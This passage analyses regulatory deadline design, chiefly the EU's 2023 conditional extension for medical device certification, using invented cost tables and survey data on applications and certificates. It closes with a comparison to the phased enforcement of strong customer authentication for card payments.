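Harsher defaults aren't always more effective. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a complete ban would cost an industry 100, but the industry sees only a 20% chance that legislators would let it happen, so the expected cost is 20. A milder restriction that would cost 40 and has an 80% chance of taking effect has an expected cost of 32, so it creates more pressure. For most listed wastes, Congress used both in sequence, starting with restrictions that companies could tolerate and following them with a ban.

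The regulator can weaken a default too. Under the 1990 Clean Air Act, if the EPA was more than 18 months late with a rule on toxic air pollution, factories and state authorities had to start working out limits for each plant themselves. Earthjustice's *EPA Violates Clean Air Act* reports that the EPA was late for more than 80 categories of plant and then delayed the cleanup date for many facilities. Earthjustice is a campaign group that sues polluters and regulators, so it is not neutral, but its complaint shows a gap in the design. Congress put the extra work on factories and states but left the late agency enough control over the timetable to postpone it.

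## Extensions that firms must qualify for

Under the American hazardous waste law, a company could get an extra year only if it had a binding contract for new treatment capacity. In 2023 the EU applied the same idea to a whole industry. It gave makers of older medical devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to replace their certificates, because there were too few notified bodies to finish sooner. This was a *conditional extension*, available only to manufacturers that took certain steps by fixed dates in 2024.

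### How a condition changes the payoffs

An extension for everyone most helps the firms that have prepared least, as the delays to the deforestation law showed. In the earlier invented example, preparing cost 10 and being unready on an enforced date cost 40. Firms stopped preparing after two deferrals, when they put the chance of enforcement at 24%. That calculation assumes a firm loses nothing if the date moves. If legislators move the final date only for firms that have applied to a certifier, a firm that hasn't applied loses 40 whether or not the date moves for others.

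Applying is only the first part of preparing, however. Suppose it costs 2 and the remaining work costs 8.

| What the firm does | Cost if the final date holds | Cost if it moves for everyone | Cost if it moves only for firms that applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepares fully | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Applies, then stops | 42 | 2 | 2 |
| Does nothing | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Under the conditional extension, every firm that can apply will, since qualifying costs 2, far less than the 40 it would otherwise risk. It will then finish the work only if it puts the chance that the final date holds above 20%, because finishing costs another 8 and stopping risks the 40. A firm that puts the chance at 24% would do nothing if it expected a general extension, but will prepare fully under a conditional one. A firm that puts it at 15% will apply, then stop and hope for more time.

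Legislators could also postpone the deadline for meeting the condition, but they have less reason to. A firm can file an application much faster than it can get a certificate, so fewer firms will miss the date. Firms can also easily prove that they applied. But because applying is easy, it is weak evidence that a firm will finish certification.

### The conditions of 2023

The *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) set the conditions for devices that already had a certificate under the old directives or that needed a notified body for the first time.

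| Condition | Date | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| The device still meets the old directive | Throughout | The notified body, through regular surveillance |
| No significant change to its design or purpose | Throughout | The manufacturer first, then the notified body or an authority |
| No unacceptable risk to health or safety | Throughout | A national authority, if it finds a problem |
| A quality management system that meets the new law | 26 May 2024 | The notified body, but only during the later assessment |
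| A formal application to a notified body | 26 May 2024 | The notified body |
| A signed agreement with that body | 26 September 2024 | Both parties |

The first two conditions were already part of the original transition. The others were new, and some were less demanding than they look. According to the European Commission's proposal, a manufacturer implicitly confirmed by applying that its quality system met the new law. It did not have to declare this, and nobody had to inspect the system at that stage. Nobody had to check every device for unacceptable risk either, but if an authority found such a risk, the extra time ended for that device.

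The application was even less demanding. The European Commission's *Extension of the MDR Transitional Period* (2023), a set of questions and answers, explains that the application did not have to include each device's technical file, which describes its design and the evidence that it is safe. The manufacturer had to list its devices, document its quality system, give the notified body enough information to check how each product had been classified, and propose a timetable for sending the rest. The notified body could sign the agreement without a full review. Deferring the technical files was sensible, since a file submitted in 2024 for an assessment in 2027 would probably need rewriting, but it allowed a manufacturer to qualify with most of its work still to do.

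A manufacturer that planned to replace an old device could apply for a certificate for the new model and keep selling the old one in the meantime. Without this option, it would have had to seek a certificate for a product it intended to drop.

The riskier devices have until December 2027, except for dental fillings, screws, staples and some other well-established implants, which have until December 2028 like the lower-risk devices. The legislators described this as a balance between patient safety and the limited capacity of notified bodies.

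Manufacturers that didn't apply could sell their old devices until 26 May 2024, even if their certificates had been due to expire earlier. Those that already had a new certificate also benefited slightly, because they could sell the old and new versions side by side until the end of the transition.

### Losing the extra time

A manufacturer could have signed an agreement in September 2024 and cancelled it in October. The regulation does not deal with this directly. It requires only that the manufacturer "has lodged" an application and that the two parties "have signed" an agreement, and a manufacturer would have done both even if it later cancelled.

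The European Commission reads the condition as continuing, so the extra time ends if the manufacturer withdraws its application or either side terminates the agreement. The manufacturer can switch to another notified body and keep the extra time if it signs the new agreement when the old one ends and transfers its application. Switching doesn't preserve the extra time if a notified body has already refused the application or certificate because the product or paperwork didn't meet the legal requirements.

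Without this reading, the agreement would do little more than qualify firms for the extension. But the reading is not binding. The document carries a disclaimer that the Commission has not formally endorsed it and that courts may interpret the law differently. Legislators could have settled the question by adding one sentence to the regulation.

The Commission also let a national authority's waiver revive a lapsed certificate only if the authority had granted the waiver before the regulation entered into force on 20 March 2023. Manufacturers therefore could not let a certificate lapse after that date and rely on a sympathetic authority to revive it.

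### Applications before and after the deadline

The Austrian National Public Health Institute regularly surveys the notified bodies for the Commission. The table shows how much their running totals rose in each two-month period. The figures come from Austrian National Public Health Institute (2025) and, for 2025, from its *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026). The table leaves out the end of 2024, when one body changed its way of counting.

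| Period | New applications | New signed agreements |
|---|---|---|
| July–August 2023 | 1,134 | 710 |
| September–October 2023 | 1,277 | 921 |
| November–December 2023 | 1,427 | 655 |
| January–February 2024 | 1,336 | 616 |
| March–April 2024 | 2,849 | 1,322 |
| May–June 2024 | 2,944 | 1,717 |
| July–August 2024 | 818 | 1,032 |
| September–October 2024 | 1,197 | 1,334 |
| January–February 2025 | 764 | 303 |

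Manufacturers submitted 5,793 applications in the four months around the May deadline, more than twice as many as in the four months before. The number fell to 2,015 over the next four months. Agreements rose again around the September deadline.

The rush of applications came so late that, days before the deadline, Gert Bos, who runs the consultancy Qserve, was still asking why so few were coming in, according to RAPS (2024).

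The condition best explains the rush. The old transition was also due to end on 26 May 2024, but it required manufacturers to have a certificate by then. Most notified bodies took more than a year to issue one, so an application filed in April 2024 would have been too late. Filing then was worthwhile only because the new rules required an application by 26 May instead of a certificate.

The totals also include applications for new devices and for changes to devices that already had a new certificate. Changes made up 4,572 of the 28,069 applications by October 2024, and 9,724 of the 32,898 by February 2026. Excluding changes, the total was about 23,500 in October 2024 and 23,200 in February 2026. Some notified bodies changed their counting methods in between, which lowered the later figure. Even so, few manufacturers seem to have applied for the first time after the deadlines, as the conditions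 would lead us to expect.

The surveys don't show how many older devices lost the extension. In the October 2024 survey, one application in five had taken more than three months to reach a signed agreement. The deadlines for applying and signing were only four months apart, so some manufacturers that applied on the last day may have missed the second deadline because their notified body was slow. By February 2026, notified bodies had refused only 989 applications, about 3% of the total.

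### Whether the applications were complete

In October 2023, a third of notified bodies estimated that fewer than a quarter of submissions arrived with documents good enough to start the review without asking for more. In June 2024, just after the deadline, almost half gave that estimate.

The quality of submissions later improved. By February 2026, 29% of notified bodies were in this lowest group, but only 14 of the 52 found more than half of submissions complete. *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), by the notified-body association Team-NB, shows a similar improvement, with the lowest group shrinking from 36% of the association's members in 2024 to 23% in 2025.

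Haste in the spring of 2024 probably made submissions worse. But the Commission had told manufacturers they could leave out their technical files, and the surveys don't show whether notified bodies counted those applications as incomplete. Manufacturers were also sending incomplete files long before the conditions existed.

### What the conditions can take credit for

The conditions affected when manufacturers applied, and probably led some to decide sooner whether an old product was worth keeping. They also gave each notified body a list of clients and a rough schedule, which nobody had in 2022. REACH's pre-registration had a similar aim but required only a short notice. Device manufacturers had to find a notified body willing to sign, which made empty claims harder.

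The industry association MedTech Europe (2025) credits conditional extensions with helping to keep devices available. The extra time surely helped, but an unconditional extension would have kept at least as many devices on the market, because it would also have covered the manufacturers that never applied. The case for the conditions is that they achieved most of the same benefit without rewarding those manufacturers.

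The rise in certificates is also hard to attribute to the conditions. The number issued grew from 10,497 in October 2024 to 18,010 in February 2026, but more notified bodies were working by then, and many of the applications dated from before the 2023 law. No comparable group of manufacturers got extra time without conditions, so nobody can measure how many would have applied anyway.

### A queue that starts at the manufacturer

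The time notified bodies take to certify has changed little so far, although a rush of applications could have overwhelmed them. In October 2024, 38% of them reported that a certificate covering both a quality system and a product took more than 18 months, compared with 41% in February 2026. Lack of capacity accounted for about a quarter of the reasons for refusal in October 2022 and only 6% in February 2026.

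Notified bodies' staff for assessing devices fell by 8% in 2025 and their outside contractors by 21%, the first fall in over ten years, according to Team-NB. *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* (Eglovitch, 2026) attributes the cuts to a lighter workload.

Many older devices don't have new certificates. By February 2026, notified bodies had signed 20,698 agreements and issued 9,664 first-time certificates. Issuing another 11,000 would take until 2030 at the early 2026 pace of about 200 a month, or until mid-2028 at the pace of about 400 a month that notified bodies reported for most of 2025. Later recounts suggest that the faster pace was an overestimate. Both dates are rough, because agreements and certificates don't match one to one and some manufacturers will drop products.

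Many files are probably still with the manufacturers. Notified bodies estimated in 2024 that manufacturers accounted for 56% of the time between agreement and certificate, and that they spent most of it revising documents. One notified body expected assessments to take longer because manufacturers now had more time to send their technical files. The conditions may therefore have moved the peak of work from 2024 to 2027 and 2028. By then the notified bodies may need the assessors they let go in 2025.

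In the invented example, these manufacturers are the ones that applied and then stopped. They may doubt the final date or hope that the reform proposed in December 2025 will make certificates cheaper. Others may still be finishing clinical studies, and the totals don't show which manufacturers are in which group.

### Small manufacturers

Preparing an application costs a ten-person company a larger share of its budget than it costs a multinational. A small manufacturer also has less influence over a notified body that has to choose among clients. Requiring another organization's signature is fair only if a firm that meets its own obligations can get that signature.

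The available data show no mass exclusion of small and medium-sized firms. They make up about 91% of the device makers that Team-NB's members serve, close to their share of the industry. But the count includes many manufacturers from outside the EU and omits those that gave up.

Makers of custom-made high-risk implants, many of them small, had a separate transition until May 2026, but they had to meet the same two 2024 deadlines for the application and the agreement. Legislators could have helped them more by setting a later application date or accepting proof that a manufacturer had applied to several notified bodies and none had room.

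### Later milestones

The device law's last milestone passed in September 2024, more than three years before the earliest final deadline. The notified body and the manufacturer are supposed to agree on a schedule for the technical files, but the regulation does not withdraw the extra time if they miss that schedule.

A second milestone could have required a complete technical file about 18 months before the end of the transition. For high-risk devices, the file would have been due at the end of June 2026. In the invented example, suppose the file accounts for 5 of the remaining cost of 8. A firm that has already paid for it needs to spend only 3 more to avoid a possible loss of 40, so it will finish if it thinks the chance of enforcement is above 7.5%. With each milestone it meets, the firm needs less confidence in the final date to keep going.

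Milestones also have drawbacks. Someone has to check them, and a firm can lose the right to sell a safe device because a document was late. Too many milestones would recreate the original problem by giving firms a series of dates they might lobby to move.

The 2024 law on diagnostics staggered its deadlines by risk. Makers of the highest-risk tests had to apply by May 2025, the next group by May 2026, and the rest have until May 2027. All of them needed a quality system by May 2025. In the four months to June 2025, notified bodies received 479 applications for diagnostics, up from 191 in the previous four months, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute. They received another 520 in the next four months, so applications did not drop suddenly as they had for devices. The numbers are small, and several new notified bodies joined during the period, but staggering should at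 least keep the whole industry from applying in the same spring.

### Card payments: extra time without a new law

The EU used a different design for *strong customer authentication*, a rule meant to reduce payment fraud. It requires customers paying online to prove their identity in two ways, for example with a password and a code sent to their phone. The rule applied from 14 September 2019. Banks could prepare on their own, but for online card payments, web shops also had to change their checkout pages, and many hadn't. Strict enforcement would have blocked many legitimate purchases.

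Legislators did not change the date, but in June 2019 the European Banking Authority, which coordinates the national supervisors, said that supervisors could give payment firms limited extra time for online card payments. To qualify, a firm had to agree a migration plan with its supervisor and carry it out quickly. In October the authority set 31 December 2020 as the end of the extra time, and it kept that date despite the pandemic.

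Because the law had not changed, its liability rules applied from the start. If a bank didn't ask for strong authentication and a fraudster used the card, the customer was generally not liable for the loss. This gave payment firms a financial reason to finish early, which the device extension did not provide.

This partly succeeded. By the spring of 2021, most cards and online shops in the EU could handle the new checks, but several national supervisors had not fully enforced the rule on 1 January 2021. Germany phased it in by payment size until mid-March, and France took longer. Britain, which had left the EU, postponed its own deadline twice and began full enforcement in March 2022.

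A shop selling across Europe therefore had to follow several timetables at once, because the customer's bank decided whether to require the extra check. The same purchase could go through with a French card and fail with a German one. Slower countries were also more attractive to fraudsters. Firms that had met the common date had paid for systems that some competitors did not yet need.

Supervisors could tailor each plan to the firm, which legislators could not do when writing one rule for thousands of device makers. But firms had less certainty, because a migration plan was an understanding with one supervisor and gave them no right to break the law. This design suits payments better than medical devices, because a payment firm usually deals with one main supervisor, and a refused payment does far less harm than a missing implant.
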